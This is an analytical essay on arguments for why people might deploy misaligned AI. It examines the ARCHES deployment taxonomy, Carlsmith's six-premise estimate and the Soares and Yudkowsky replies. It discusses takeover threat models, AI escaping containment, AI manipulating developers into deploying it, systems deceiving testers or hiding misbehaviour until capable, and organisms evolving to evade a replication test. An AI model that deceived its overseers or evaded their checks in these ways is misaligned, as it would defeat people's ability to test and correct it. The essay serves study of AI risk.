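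Ngo stated the deployment step and gave reasons that an opponent can dispute, though in only a few paragraphs. The comparison with phones is the weakest part. Customers buy digital assistants freely because the assistants have done them little harm, which does not show that they would buy one whose predecessors had attacked their owners. Ngo partly anticipated this objection. He thought that people would agree on a response much more easily if AI took decades to surpass them, particularly if weaker systems misbehaved in ways that would clearly be catastrophic in stronger ones. He was also confident that people in power would act if they saw that they were losing it.

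Even so, he worried that the warnings might not come, because any AI too weak to betray people successfully might know it was too weak and not try.

A reader replied to Ngo that treating the problem as a lack of cooperation was too optimistic. The reader expected active conflict, in which people would use AGIs as allies against other people, remove safety constraints and accept risks they would otherwise refuse. These people might even judge, correctly, that the AGI's aims were closer to their own than the enemy's were. This corresponds to high enmity in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where competitors knowingly drop their precautions.

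The philosopher Toby Ord published another broad case the same year in *The Precipice*, a book on risks to humanity's long-term future. Carlsmith lists Ord and Ngo among those who compare humanity's position with that of other species, arguing that chimpanzees would have been wise to think carefully before creating humans, and that humans should be equally careful about creating something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but "far from airtight". Unlike chimpanzees, which did nothing to steer human evolution, people will control much of how they build AI systems and how much power they give them. The comparison is a reason to be cautious about building such systems, but it gives no reason to expect people to be incautious, so the deployment step still needs a further argument.

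### Five ways to deploy a fatal system

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch, at Berkeley, and David Krueger, in Montreal, treat deployment as the event to explain, asking how a society could make the mistake of deploying AI that humanity cannot survive. They avoid the idea of superintelligence because an AI could be deadly without outdoing people at everything, just as a virus can kill its host by replicating faster than the immune system can respond.

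Critch and Krueger call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and people could not stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to try. An AI might become prepotent by outperforming the world's scientists and engineers, by copying itself very quickly, or by manipulating nations into giving up their resources. A "misaligned prepotent AI", or MPAI, is one whose deployment would create conditions in which humans cannot survive. "Misaligned" here describes the outcome of deployment, whereas Carlsmith uses it to describe a problem with the system's objectives.

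An MPAI deployment event happens either when people deploy an MPAI or when an AI they have already deployed becomes one. The second case fits gradual progress. A company could release a harmless system after honest and thorough tests, and the system could become deadly years later. A rule that applied only to the day of release would not cover this case.

Critch and Krueger sort these events with a series of questions about the developers. A case belongs to the earliest type that fits:

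- Type 1a is uncoordinated development, where no single team was mainly responsible for the MPAI. One group deploys an AI that manages machine-learning projects and lacks some crucial ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it, and the deployed AI finds the algorithm and uses it.
- Type 1b is unrecognized prepotence, where one team was responsible but did not realise how powerful its system was or would become. The team may have stopped paying attention after the release, or never measured the system's power in the first place.
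- Type 1c is unrecognized misalignment, where the team knew that the system was prepotent but overestimated how well it was aligned. The developers might have intended to use it for some great and permanent benefit.
- Type 1d is involuntary deployment, where the team understood the danger and did not permit the deployment. Somebody might release the system by accident, hackers or soldiers might take it, or it might find its own way out. A war could also leave humanity too weak to survive a system that it could previously have lived with.
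- Type 1e is voluntary deployment, where the developers knew and went ahead. They might not care about human survival, or they might be terrorists who hope to control the system and threaten their enemies. Somebody might also have talked them into it with a confusing moral argument, and that somebody might be an AI.

Most of the explanations that earlier authors gave fit into Critch and Krueger's categories. Bostrom's sandbox story is a case of unrecognized misalignment, and the AI-box experiments concerned involuntary deployment. Uncoordinated development is the new category, because nobody in it makes a decision that looks like releasing a dangerous AI. Critch and Krueger compare it to carbon emissions, where each country follows its own economic interests and the damage comes from their combined emissions.

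However, the questions about recognition allow only a yes or a no, so an important case doesn't clearly fit. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its system is fatal and releases it for profit. Unrecognized misalignment is a poor description, because the company has recognized the danger. Voluntary deployment doesn't clearly fit either, because the company doesn't know that the system is fatal and doesn't match the examples given, which are deployers who are indifferent to human survival, malicious or confused.

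Critch and Krueger place this kind of motive among the social conditions that make the five types more likely. The first condition is an unsafe development race, which makes mistakes about power and alignment more likely and leaves less time for security against theft or accidental release. A losing military group might even deploy its system in desperation.

Another condition is the economic displacement of humans. Idealistic people might set up companies run entirely by AI to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient. Such companies could later move into mining, oil drilling or forestry, until they could sustain an economy without people. Humans would have nothing to offer in exchange for clean air and food. Critch and Krueger classify this as uncoordinated development because no one would have deployed the machine economy as a whole. The scenario resembles the first part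 of Christiano's story and would probably end in extinction.

The remaining conditions are human enfeeblement, in which people lose skills and judgement by relying on machines, and a breakdown in public discussion of the risk. If too many warnings turn out to be false, people may stop listening. The subject may also become tied to a political party, or too secret for researchers to discuss.

Critch and Krueger say their main goal is not to argue that AI catastrophe is likely, and they do not say how probable any type is. They also ask why people would not build beneficial AI that stopped short of prepotence, but leave the question open. ARCHES therefore shows in detail what a defence of the deployment step would have to cover, but does not provide one.

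### Whether the argument shifted

By 2019 some people in the field were asking whether it still held the same conclusion but for different reasons. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, wrote that *Superintelligence* treats alignment as the source of the risk, assumes a discontinuous jump in capability, and concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely. In his account, Christiano and Katja Grace kept the focus on alignment but dropped the assumption of a jump. Others dropped the focus on alignment too, and worried that people would misuse AI or that it would make war between great powers more likely. He thought the newer arguments were generally less detailed, and asked people who prioritized AI to say which arguments motivated them.

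Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, had reported something similar a few months earlier. At a conference on beneficial AGI, he was struck by how much people's reasons for concern differed, and he counted at least six distinct arguments. He regarded this variety as weak evidence against the arguments' quality, because a field that keeps its conclusions while changing its reasons may be rationalising. He also gave a counterexample from the researcher Beth Barnes, which was that people who worried about nuclear weapons in the 1930s would have had very different reasons too, and would have been right to worry. He thought more "descriptions of deployment scenarios" would be particularly useful.

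Wei Dai objected that the charge was unfair to early authors, who had discussed many of the supposedly new arguments without writing them up clearly. He recalled that early interest in a single dominant AI came partly from the fear that competition among many would end badly. Ngo apologised and said he thought that over ten years researchers had come to worry less about AI systems that rewrite themselves and more about what happens when developers use more computing power, and that more of them had come to expect a slow takeoff. He suggested that newcomers might have brought new views, that some of the original authors might have changed their minds, or that readers had misunderstood what those authors emphasised, but he doubted that any one of these explained everything.

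Ngo later added a note saying that his views had shifted significantly. He now saw several of the six arguments as parts of a single argument, which he developed in his 2020 work.

Carlsmith answered Adamczewski, Garfinkel and Ngo in a footnote. He thought the argument had drifted somewhat in places, but that its basic thrust had been "pretty constant" for him and various people he knew. He described that thrust as the idea that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and might have default incentives to disempower humans if their objectives were problematic. He did not regard claims about a sudden takeoff as essential to it.

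Christiano's post contains evidence for both views. He wrote that none of his concerns were novel, and that with a fast enough takeoff the basic problems would be essentially the same but would occur inside one laboratory. This supports Carlsmith's view. But he also wrote that the broad deployment he described becomes less likely as progress gets faster, so in his account the speed of progress affects how the danger reaches the world.

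Carlsmith's summary can stay the same as the arguments change because it covers only what powerful agents might do if their objectives were wrong, not whether people would use such agents. Bostrom and Christiano could both accept it while giving very different accounts of release. *Superintelligence* describes a few researchers who act on misleading tests and get no second chance, whereas *What failure looks like* describes millions of people adopting useful products over many years. Adamczewski was comparing complete arguments, including their accounts of release, and those arguments clearly changed.

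He was also right about the detail, since Christiano gives one sentence to the states that try to slow down and Ngo gives a few paragraphs to the market. People also continued to disagree about whether an argument for catastrophe needs a sudden jump in capability. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum post about a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes sceptics who think people could adjust alignment as they went along if AI improved gradually.

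Carlsmith's argument also shows the change. One of its premises compares aligned systems with misaligned ones that are "superficially attractive to deploy", a phrase with no equivalent in Bostrom's 2014 summary of his own argument.

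## 2021: Carlsmith gives deployment its own chapter

The phrase "superficially attractive to deploy" comes from the third of six premises in Carlsmith's argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He chose 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the premises were true.

Carlsmith's premises are about APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It has agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to represent what the system would gain from having more power over people. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves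 but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board.

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build APS systems, and to afford them. | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that are still superficially attractive to deploy. | 40% |
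| 4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them. | 65% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

The six probabilities multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but didn't change the six figures, so they don't show which premise he had come to find more likely.

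Carlsmith claims little precision for these estimates. His low and high guesses for every premise give results ranging from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Rohin Shah, one of the critics Carlsmith had set out to answer, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% from his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's. He then decided he had probably set premise 4 too low, and raising it brought his result to about 4%.

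### A decision without its own number

Premise 4 is about systems that people have already deployed, but Carlsmith doesn't state in any earlier premise that people will deploy them. Premise 2 comes closest. He first states it as a claim about incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems, but when he gives it a probability near the end of the report, it covers only incentives to build them.

He also uses "incentive" broadly. If people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, he counts that as an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay more for fireproof ones. This kind of incentive can exist even if nobody wants the dangerous version. Premise 3 compares the difficulty of two engineering tasks, so it could be true even if every laboratory built attractive, misaligned systems and then kept them switched off.

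Carlsmith's estimates for premises 3 and 4 each include part of the decision to deploy, along with technical questions about what the systems would do. Under premise 3, he expects regulation, liability, public backlash and fear of personal harm to make doubtful systems less attractive. Under premise 4, he says people will have strong incentives to avoid failures that cost trillions.

A reader who disagrees with Carlsmith about deployment cannot tell how far to change either figure. The figure for premise 4 might combine a 90% chance that somebody deploys such a system with a 72% chance that the damage follows, or a 70% chance with a 93% chance. Someone who puts the chance of deployment at 50% would get 36% for the premise in the first case and 46% in the second.

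Carlsmith gives a reason not to add a seventh premise: people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list tends to produce a lower total. But a short list, he notes, can hide conditions that all have to hold. As a check, he restates the argument with only three premises and again gets about 5%. Deployment is even less explicit in that version, because the last premise goes straight to the harm that deployed systems do. He thinks it might be valuable to expand the argument beyond six premises, but does not try.

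The three-premise version shows how much Carlsmith relies on incentives. He gives the premise about attractive, misaligned systems 35% in this version instead of 40%. The premise no longer assumes strong incentives to build APS systems, and he expects fewer dangerous systems to look worth deploying without them. For the two figures to be consistent, the premise's probability must be only about 15% when incentives are weak.

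### What the makers believe and what they count

In the chapter on deployment, Carlsmith takes up the critics' question of why anyone would deploy an AI agent that will end up seeking power in unintended ways. He assumes that a particular system would do this, and considers what could lead a company or a government to deploy it.

The makers of an AI system may not know that it will behave badly once deployed. Whether they know depends on how hard they have looked, how good their tests are, how closely those tests resemble real use, whether the system is deceiving them, and how much experience the field has had with similar failures. A system that behaves well in tests without deceiving anyone, but badly in use, falls between Bostrom's deceptive AI and Garfinkel's obviously defective cleaning robot.

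Carlsmith next considers the benefits the makers expect if the system is aligned. These include profit, power, prestige, the chance to cure diseases, and the thrill of discovery, for which he cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's remark that the prospect was "too sweet". Two other motives exist only because of competitors. The makers may feel they have to keep up, or may want to stop somebody else from deploying a similar system first.

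Some of these benefits remain even if the system is misaligned. Its makers might profit for years before it misbehaves, or expect to contain the misbehaviour when it comes. The toy calculation near the start of this report ignored such profits, so deployment looked irrational for anyone sure of the danger. On Carlsmith's fuller account, a company could be certain that its system would cause trouble in five years and still deploy it for the profits before then.

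Against deployment, the makers have to count the commercial losses and personal danger described earlier, and they may also care about everyone else.

Katja Grace had pressed Carlsmith on whether a result still counts as unintended if the designers thought it likely and went ahead. He decided that it does, while admitting that this "isn't particularly principled". His argument can therefore cover designers who knowingly accept a risk as well as those who are mistaken.

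### Externalities and competition

Carlsmith identifies four factors that make a bad deployment more likely: externalities and competition, the number of actors, the usefulness of the systems, and deception.

A second invented example extends the earlier toy calculation to include a rival. Suppose a laboratory sees a 2% chance that its system is misaligned. It gains 100 if the system is aligned. If the system is misaligned, the laboratory loses 1,000 and society as a whole loses 100,000. The expected value of deployment to the laboratory is

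0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 98 − 20 = **+78**.

Once the social loss replaces the private one, the expected value is

0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 100,000 = 98 − 2,000 = **−1,902**.

The laboratory would deploy at any risk below about 9.1%, whereas the second calculation favours deployment only below about 0.1%.

The example counts the laboratory's own gain as the only benefit to society, which is unfair to the laboratory. A system that cured common diseases would be worth far more than its maker earned from it. But the total benefit would have to be more than 20 times the laboratory's gain to justify a 2% risk of this size.

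If a rival is about to deploy and waiting would cost the laboratory 50 in lost business, deploying at a 2% risk is better than waiting by 128 instead of 78. The highest risk the laboratory would accept rises from 9.1% to 13.6%. With these numbers, the rival makes much less difference than the externality.

The rival affects the laboratory's decision more if the rival's failure would also hurt the laboratory. Suppose the two use the same methods, so that their systems are either both sound or both misaligned, and that one failure does as much damage as two. If the rival deploys, the laboratory risks losing 1,000 whether or not it deploys too, so this loss is no longer a reason to wait. The laboratory then does better by deploying, however high the risk.

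At a risk of 12%, for example, deploying is worth 88 − 120 = −32 to the laboratory. If the rival waits, the laboratory would rather wait too and get nothing. If the rival deploys, waiting is worth −50 − 120 = −170, so the laboratory deploys. Each would wait if it could trust the other to wait, which makes inspections or a treaty valuable to both. At a risk of 2%, trust would not help, because each would deploy even if it were sure the other would wait.

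Carlsmith compares the externality to carbon emissions, except that people who burn fuel hardly suffer from their own emissions, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill the people who released the system. He gives two reasons why this might not restrain them. First, a single deployment may add very little to the total risk, even though 1,000 deployments, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, would have a 63% chance of causing at least one. Second, people sometimes knowingly risk their lives for power, military victory, an ideology or a scientific discovery. He expects some would accept a real chance of their own death, though probably not an overwhelming one.

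### The number of actors

Carlsmith expects more and more groups to become able to build APS systems once one group can, unless someone actively prevents it. These groups will differ in how cautious they are, how much they have to gain and which laws apply to them.

Suppose ten laboratories face the invented payoffs above, without the loss from waiting, and the true risk is 12%. Deploying would be a mistake even by their own selfish standards. If nine estimate the risk correctly but the tenth puts it at 5%, the tenth will deploy. Carlsmith suggests comparing this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize most. Adding laboratories makes it more likely that one of them is badly wrong, even if the average laboratory is as careful as before.

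Careless groups may also end up with the most powerful systems, since they can put into capability the resources that others put into alignment. But Carlsmith notes that responsible groups often have more money and talent, and that the systems' safety may not vary much from one group to another. If alignment is easy, careless groups will achieve it too, so the number of actors adds to the danger only to the extent that alignment requires care.

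### Useful enough to tempt people

People want useful systems, which at first discourages them from deploying misaligned ones, as Garfinkel had argued. Carlsmith expects even very irresponsible people to test a system extensively before relying on it. He suggests that GPT-3 was already an example of misalignment making a system less useful. It appeared to know a lot about basic medicine, but users had trouble getting at this knowledge, partly because OpenAI had trained it to predict text rather than to be helpful.

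A system that meets this requirement is much harder to refuse. Carlsmith illustrates the temptation with a thought experiment about genetically engineered chimpanzees that are far more intelligent than humans. Scientists confine them in a laboratory and reward their intellectual work with food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can clearly design vaccines, find cures for cancer and devise winning strategies for generals, businesses and politicians. They do this work when the rewards are right, but they don't care about helping people, and in some circumstances they would seize power to get more food and entertainment.

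Carlsmith thinks people around the world would find it increasingly difficult not to use the chimpanzees. In a new pandemic, people would feel strong pressure to ask them for a vaccine. Politicians who refused their help would lose elections to politicians who accepted it, and cautious companies and armies would fall behind less cautious ones. As people consulted the chimpanzees about more and more things, the chimpanzees would get chances to take power that they never had in the laboratory.

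The chimpanzee thought experiment supports the claim that people might use agents they know to be untrustworthy, which Bostrom's sandbox story could not support. Nobody in the thought experiment misreads a test. Nobody has to decide to set the chimpanzees free either, because each user gives them only a little more influence. The thought experiment therefore also fits a world in which AI improves gradually and people have plenty of warning.

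The argument assumes that nothing safer can do the same work. If ordinary software could design the vaccine, few people would use the chimpanzees for it. Drexler had made much the same point about specialised AI services, and Carlsmith addresses it under premise 2. He thinks that many valuable tasks require planning and an understanding of the world, but he says it would be a substantial comfort if APS systems were not uniquely useful.

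The thought experiment also groups together uses with very different risks. Doctors can try a vaccine on volunteers before they give it to millions, and the chimpanzees can stay locked up throughout. A general can't test the chimpanzees' battle plan in a comparable way before following it. A careful society might accept the vaccine and refuse the battle plan, which would meet the most sympathetic need for the chimpanzees' help, fighting the pandemic, at a much lower risk. Carlsmith would presumably reply that some countries would not be so careful, in which case competition between countries matters more to the argument than the pandemic does.

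### Deception as one cause among several

Bostrom relied on deception to explain why anyone would release a dangerous AI, whereas Carlsmith treats deception as something that makes the other problems worse. An AI trying to get deployed might even appeal to people's moral concern about how they treat it, whether or not that concern was justified.

Carlsmith expects people to be aware that a system might deceive them, and to see crude deceptions by crude systems first. He doubts this experience would be enough. An adult can easily spot a child's lies, but may be fooled by a much cleverer adult.

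He cites Luke Muehlhauser's description of an experiment in which simulated organisms showed a very simple form of deception. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast the organisms replicated. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there, so they survived and kept replicating outside it. Ofria then varied the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some still passed the test.

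The experiment is weak evidence that an AI would set out to deceive its makers, because these organisms had no plans and no idea that anyone was testing them. It better supports the more modest claim that selecting for good results on a test can produce behaviour that appears only in the test.

Carlsmith does not know how common deliberate deception would be. He calls it a fairly specific behaviour because the system has to care about being deployed, have enough to gain from it and escape detection by people who are looking for it. Where these conditions do not hold, he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems in advance. This is one of his reasons for giving premise 3 a probability below one half.

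### What came from the critics

Carlsmith writes that he wanted to take into account objections or new framings of the problem from people including Shah, Pinker, Drexler, Garfinkel, and LeCun and Zador. Garfinkel's influence is the easiest to trace, because Carlsmith thanks or cites him in many footnotes.

Some of these footnotes accompany reasons for doubting the argument. Carlsmith believes he first heard the house-cleaning example from Garfinkel. He also draws on an unpublished document by Garfinkel for reasons the economy might make little use of APS systems, such as the benefits of specialisation. Garfinkel pointed out to him that companies can recall a product quickly after a failure, and Garfinkel and Holden Karnofsky suggested ways AI differs from climate change.

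Carlsmith also thanks Garfinkel in footnotes to his arguments for the deployment step, both in his discussion of externalities and, along with two other people, where he argues that people may knowingly risk their own deaths. In his 2020 interview, Garfinkel did not discuss a company that expects a profit and would bear little of the damage, but such a company is central to Carlsmith's chapter. Their discussion therefore seems to have strengthened the case for the deployment step as well as the case against it. The footnotes do not show whether Garfinkel agreed with Carlsmith's conclusion.

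### Why warnings may not be enough

Carlsmith quotes Garfinkel's interview to dispute one point in it, Garfinkel's hope that people would heed the warnings that gradual progress gives them. Carlsmith agrees that weak systems would probably provide warning shots, and thinks researchers may try to provoke them in controlled conditions. But he gives three reasons these warnings might not be enough.

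The first is that people may notice a problem but be unable to solve it. They may also mistake a superficial fix for a solution, such as training that removes only the lies they can detect.

Carlsmith also expects fewer warnings as systems become more capable, even if alignment methods have not improved, because a better planner is better at predicting which attempts to gain power would fail. He thinks an AI might come to recognise the advantages of power and the dangers of being caught at almost the same time. The period of open misbehaviour could then be very short, even if AI in general was improving slowly. People might wrongly conclude that they had fixed the earlier problems, or that those problems had come from a lack of intelligence.

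His third reason is that some people may understand the warnings and go ahead anyway, because they think the risk is lower than others do or will accept more risk for profit or power. He finds it plausible that all the reasonably cautious groups in the world will eventually know that certain AI systems are dangerous, and that other groups will use them anyway.

This third reason matters most for the deployment step, since the other two explain only how people could remain ignorant or fail to find a remedy. Carlsmith supports it with the history of climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at high levels by the late 1960s, and scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. More than 30 years later, the problem was still getting worse. He acknowledges that harm from AI might be more immediate, more direct and easier to trace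 to whoever caused it, which would make a response more likely.

Later in the report he gives examples that point the other way. Nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to use less nuclear power, perhaps to their detriment. Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950, and people have largely refrained from human cloning for ethical reasons. He can imagine a frightening enough accident leading governments to agree to large-scale bans that would otherwise seem out of the question.

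These cases differ partly in how much people had to give up. Countries that turned away from nuclear power could burn coal and gas instead, and hardly anyone's income depended on cloning humans, but whole economies ran on fossil fuels. If APS systems become as useful as Carlsmith expects, giving them up would be more like giving up fossil fuels. But an AI that stole money or seized a power grid would alarm people much as a nuclear accident does, so they would probably react faster than they have to climate change.

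Carlsmith takes warnings into account in his probability estimates. He expects a good number of warning shots before any failure large enough to satisfy premise 4, so the premise can be true only if people respond to them inadequately. He still thinks the premise is more likely than not to be true, given the earlier premises, mainly because some groups are less cautious than others and he is pessimistic about international cooperation.

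### Causes without a forecast

Carlsmith raises an objection to his argument about competition that he does not fully answer. Pharmaceutical companies also gain by reaching the market first, yet they have not raced to the bottom on safety. He suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability may have raised the "bottom" high enough. He adds that game theory models are very different from "the concrete mess of social and political reality". The same abstract pressures to cut corners plausibly exist in many industries, and he considers it an empirical question in each case, including AI, how far they lead to unsafe products.

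The comparison with medicines shows that competition does not have to produce reckless behaviour, but it is less reassuring about the worst failures. Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. In the invented example, a laboratory worth 1,000 could not compensate society for a loss of 100,000, and no court could make it pay after a catastrophe that ended human control. Regulators would have to stop the system beforehand, as they can with a drug that has not passed its trials, but they would depend on tests that a misaligned system might pass.

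By the standard this report applied to *Superintelligence*, Carlsmith states the deployment step and defends it with reasons an opponent can dispute. He argues that a growing number of groups will be tempted to deploy AI agents that have proved useful and seem to behave well. Some may deploy a dangerous system by mistake, because testing has limits. Others may knowingly accept the risk, because they face competition and other people would bear some of the harm. He also briefly discusses systems that gain influence before anyone deploys them.

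The chapter describes several causes that could lead people to deploy misaligned systems, and argues that each could operate even if most people are sensible. It does not prove that people will deploy such systems. To forecast whether they will, Carlsmith would have to show how strong these causes are compared with the incentives for safety he describes at the start of the chapter. His real-world comparisons don't settle this, because people failed to act on climate change but largely succeeded in managing the risks of medicines and cloning.

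Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a form for people assessing the report, asked them for rough probabilities because even these are better than words like "plausible". When Carlsmith sums up the chapter on deployment, he says it "seems plausible" that attractive misaligned systems will be much easier to build than fully aligned ones, and he uses the same words about how hard it will be to control what those systems encounter. He does not put a number there on the chance that somebody will deploy a misaligned system.

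## 2021 to 2026: the reply that building the system is enough

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to assess Carlsmith's report, and twelve of them allowed him to publish their comments. Their estimates of the risk by 2070 range from about one in five million to more than 77%. Garfinkel, whose criticism had shaped much of the report, put it at 0.4%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%.

Some reviewers thought Carlsmith had described deployment too narrowly. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the chapter focused on rational people weighing costs and benefits and said too little about their biases. The forecaster Eli Lifland pointed out that the premises leave out systems that people deploy even though they don't look attractive. An anonymous software engineer objected to the comparison with climate change, because far more people can emit carbon than will ever be able to build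 an APS system. If so, an agreement not to deploy such systems would need fewer parties than a climate treaty.

Nate Soares (2021) gave the highest estimate, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. At the time, Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. He doubted that a dangerous AI would have to look safe, or even be released, before it could do fatal harm.

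### How bad a system can look

Soares suspected that much of his disagreement with Carlsmith was over the phrase "superficially attractive to deploy". He expected the last stage of AI development to be chaotic, and gave examples of what people might do. In one, developers whose system is drawing up plans to kill everyone retrain it until the plans stop appearing, then carry on despite warnings that they have only hidden the problem. In another, a state has obtained a copy of the code and is already running it dangerously, so the original team decides that deploying its own system is the smaller risk.

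He thought people in such corners would hardly care how good the system looked and would talk themselves into believing it was fine. He cited the 2016 American election and the response to the coronavirus as evidence of how the world handles serious matters.

Carlsmith found the stolen-code example easy to imagine. But he thought that if the head of a leading laboratory saw an AI literally planning to kill everyone, the alarm would be much greater than Soares supposed. He also pointed out that incompetence sometimes makes people too cautious, as with nuclear power.

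Both of Soares's examples still contain a decision to deploy. They make that decision more likely by lowering the standard a system must meet before somebody uses it. They therefore count against Carlsmith's wording and his optimism about people, but they don't show that the deployment step is unnecessary.

Soares came closer to showing that when he discussed what counts as acting in the world. He cared little whether an AI controlled machinery directly or only designed tiny machines that people then built. Carlsmith's definition also counts following an AI's designs as deploying it, but the people in the laboratory might think they were only asking the AI a question, not deploying it.

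Carlsmith answered that the danger depends on how the AI arrived at the design. He imagined one AI that aims only to produce, in a single attempt, a plan that a second AI will rate as likely to work. That aim gives the first AI no reason to favour a plan for taking over the world. Soares replied that an AI able to produce workable plans would already be close to dangerous. He added that anyone who could reliably give it such a limited aim would have solved the hard part of alignment.

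They also disagreed about how much time people would have. Soares's argument required only that alignment be too hard to finish between the day one team had a sufficiently capable AI and the day somebody deployed one. He did not expect it to be harder than every other technical problem. Carlsmith expected years of useful work on weaker systems, followed by long delays before large-scale use. He did not think an army would give the first advanced AI it obtained control of its nuclear weapons.

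Carlsmith worried that picturing a "big red deploy button" would mislead people. In practice, he thought, developers would try a system in limited settings, see what went wrong and take back some of its influence. Any single extension of that influence might be fatal, but the probability depends on everything the developers have learned by then.

### Multiplying many premises

Soares also distrusted multiplying the premises' probabilities together. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each premise a probability near one half, so six premises multiply to about 1.5% and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Yudkowsky had called this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy.

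On this view, part of the mistake is to judge the later premises without considering whether the earlier ones came true. If the first two or three surprising claims on a list come true, whoever wrote the list probably understood the situation, so the remaining claims deserve much more confidence than they did at the start.

Carlsmith had anticipated the objection. He shortened the argument to three premises and, in his appendix, also rewrote it as a case for things going well. He gives a 35% chance that people will not be able to build and afford APS systems by 2070. If they can, he gives a 65% chance that attractive, misaligned systems will not be much easier to build than aligned ones. If the misaligned systems are much easier to build, he gives an 80% chance that they will not disempower humanity. Together, these figures give about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe, which matches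 his original estimate. He hoped this version would expose bias in readers who give any claim a low probability because doubt seems like a virtue, though he did not think it removed every bias.

Soares replied that turning the argument around in this way does not help. The catastrophe version requires every premise to hold, while in the optimistic version any one premise is enough for survival, so middling probabilities still favour survival. He proposed instead an argument in which survival requires several things at once, such as at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that humanity had a 22.5% chance of survival.

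Carlsmith doubted that survival requires all three, since people might manage with less time or a less competent culture. He added that some predictions do have many conditions, and that multiplying probabilities is the right way to estimate them. One example is the chance of being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery.

The published reviews give some idea of how much the number of premises matters. Daniel Kokotajlo, who shared Soares's worry, gave six probabilities that multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, so multiplying the premises does seem to have understated what he believed. Lifland's six probabilities, however, multiply to 30%, which matches his overall estimate for this kind of catastrophe, so using six premises does not necessarily produce a tiny number.

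Soares got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. Using the longer list lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, while the gap between him and Carlsmith was more than 70. Most of that gap comes from the two premises that follow the one about timing. Soares gave each of them 95%, for a product of about 90%, while Carlsmith gave them 35% and 20%, for a product of 7%. They disagreed about how hard alignment is, how people would behave and how suddenly AI would become dangerous, and rearranging the premises would not have settled those disagreements.

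Carlsmith says that his estimate is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. His first example is an AI that gains influence even though nobody finds it attractive to deploy. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for everything the premises leave out. Soares's own estimate was 77%, and he told Carlsmith that this kind of unintentional deployment made up most of the risk he saw beyond that.

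### The fatal step as building

Yudkowsky made this case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster. He argued that the decisive moment is the first attempt to operate an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. Engineers usually learn from failure, but nobody would survive this one to do so. In his argument, switching on such a system to test it already counts as the critical attempt, so a product launch has no special importance.

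Yudkowsky and Soares put the same claim in the title of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where "it" is superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction for general readers, also says that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build such a system. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

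On this view, line 3 of the chain near the start of this report, where misaligned systems gain influence, follows almost automatically from line 1, because the people who build the system do not get to decide separately whether to use it.

If building the system is enough, the human part of the argument is easier to defend. A company that would never sell a dangerous AI might well build one, because it expects to test the AI first and keep it switched off if the results are bad. But the technical part becomes harder to defend, because the AI has to win from inside a laboratory, against people who watch it and control its power supply.

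The importance of the release decision depends on the technical question of whether an unreleased system would take over anyway. Suppose that people will certainly build a misaligned system, that there is an even chance they will release it, and that a release leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. The probability that they release it and catastrophe follows is then 40%. If a system kept in the laboratory would take over 5% of the time, the total probability of catastrophe rises to 42.5%. If it would do so 80% of the time, the total is 80% whether or not people release it.

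### Why people would build it

"If anyone builds it" is a conditional, so a prediction of catastrophe also needs the claim that somebody will build it. *AGI Ruin* bases that claim on competition. Yudkowsky argued that the necessary chips are everywhere and that researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expected that about two years after the leading group became able to destroy the world, five more groups would be able to as well. If the strongest groups all abstained, he argued, they would only delay the disaster until a weaker one caught up.

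This is Carlsmith's argument about the number of actors, applied to building a system instead of releasing it. It is strong for the same reason, that one careless group is enough, and it is open to the same reply. Governments that took the danger seriously could restrict the chips, and nothing in the argument shows that they could not. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the work everywhere, so they treat the claim that people will build such a system as a forecast that policy can still change.

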